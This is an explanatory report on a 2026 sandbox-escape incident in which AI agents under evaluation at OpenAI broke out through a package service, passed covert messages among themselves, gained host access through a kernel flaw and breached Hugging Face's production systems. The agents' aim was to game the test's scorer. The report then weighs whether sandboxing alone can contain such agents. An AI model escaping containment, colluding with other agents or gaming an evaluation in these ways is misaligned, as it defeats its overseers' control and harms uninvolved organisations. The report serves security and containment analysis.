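### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face

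The best-known sandbox failure so far centred on an allowlist with a single internal entry. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in finding and exploiting software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, each run had its own container without direct internet access. Agents could install software through JFrog's package service, Artifactory, which OpenAI hosted on its own network and which could download from the internet.

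OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had tested and validated this sandbox. Agents still reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. They ran code on 41 of its dataset-processing machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI let outside researchers study the models' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through Artifactory. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Artifactory isn't designed to hide one user's activity from another, and the permissions the agents needed to install packages also let them leave messages. The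 investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They didn't check the claims in OpenAI's report.

The agents were mostly trying to pass their test. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's timeline, which describes the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat the evaluation. METR adds that the agents seemed more interested in how the scorer worked than in stealing answers. The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages.

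OpenAI had several chances to intervene. An internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but they let it continue. Heavy agent traffic made Artifactory unavailable on 4 July, and the next day responders found that somebody had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed, and failed to act on, several warnings.

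| Missing or weak control | How it mattered | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|---|
| A barrier against indirect internet access | Sandboxes without internet access could reach a service that had it | Removed Artifactory from these sandboxes, and began adding separate network controls at the sandbox and the cluster |
| Separation between runs | Many workloads shared one Artifactory account, and agents could see one another's activity | Took the shared credential out of new workloads before the attack, then disabled the repositories that carried messages |
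| A strong, up-to-date kernel boundary | On 19 July, agents took over a host through a kernel flaw that was already public | Required a microVM for every workload in this environment |
| Monitoring of the models' reasoning | OpenAI monitored many training runs this way, but not these evaluations | Required it for all training and evaluations with tools that involve models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
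| Rules for stopping a run | Leaders handling the July outage didn't know how significant the messages were | Responders must pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is false |

Removing the shared credential didn't stop the messages, which resumed on 8 July. A proxy that injected the credential would not have stopped them either, because the agents could misuse the access OpenAI had given them without stealing an account.

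The incident is good evidence of the kernel's relative importance. On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their containers. One of them then tried to reach the internet, but OpenAI's outbound controls blocked it. It got out through Artifactory, the package service, as other agents had the day before. The package service therefore mattered more than the container boundary in the attack on Hugging Face. The container boundary did matter on 19 July, when the kernel flaw helped agents move from one container to administrator access over a research cluster at OpenAI.

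Hugging Face's data-processing system could be made to run code supplied with an uploaded dataset, another case of a trusted program acting on an untrusted file. Some of its users had left working credentials in public places. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company closed the paths that ran the code, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and tightened the rules for what may run on its clusters. Serious alerts now reach a responder within minutes, any day of the week. The company found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets.

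### Whether a better configuration would have been enough

In a September essay, *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Johns Hopkins University cryptographer Matthew Green says he is mostly refereeing other people's arguments (Green, 2026). He harshly criticizes OpenAI's operations. He says a team saw the messages in May and did nothing, and the company rebuilt Artifactory without patching a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks.

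These lapses support the view that ordinary security work would have prevented the incident. SANS Internet Storm Center shares this view, calling the escape a "classic containment failure". It advises operators to isolate such tests completely, with no path to production credentials or the open internet.

Some of the lapses mattered more than others. Patching the kernel would have protected OpenAI's cluster on 19 July, but the attack on Hugging Face was over by then. Stopping the runs after the warnings in May or June would probably have prevented that attack. Supplying all the packages in advance and removing the live package service would probably have prevented it too, because the agents' known routes to the internet in July went through that service. ExploitGym's tasks need vulnerable programs to attack, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that those programs had to be online.

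The opposing argument is that nobody knew about the Artifactory flaws the agents used to get out, so a careful operator could have reviewed every setting and still missed them. OpenAI concludes that no single control "should ever be assumed to be fully robust". That conclusion is convenient for a company that ignored warnings, but the flaws were real, and JFrog had to fix them.

A later escape makes it harder to rely on configuration alone. Green reports that in September, weeks after announcing stricter network controls, OpenAI paused further training of its latest internal model because an agent had used the name-lookup system to reach an outside chatbot. A configuration gives operators little assurance if people recognise its faults only after each escape, even if, as supporters of better configuration can argue, name lookups are a familiar gap that OpenAI should have closed. The useful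 test is whether independent attackers, given time and capable models, fail to escape a set-up that its owners have declared finished.

Independent controls help most when many agents are trying to escape the sandbox. If each of 1,200 agents has a 1% chance of getting past a single control, about 12 will succeed. With a second control that fails equally rarely and for unrelated reasons, each agent's chance falls to 1 in 10,000, and the chance that any of the 1,200 succeeds is about 11%. But if both controls make an exception for the same package service, one flaw in that service defeats both. If the agents share what they learn, only one of them needs to succeed.

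No sandbox configuration can fully prevent misuse by an agent that needs outside access to do its job. Safety then depends on how the model behaves and on whether somebody can stop it in time. Mythos 5 misused such access in the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 runs. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI considers its own incident as much an alignment failure as a security failure.

OpenAI has some evidence that both can improve. In preliminary tests, using the instructions and harness from its products made models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI already knew about the behaviour when it improved the monitors.
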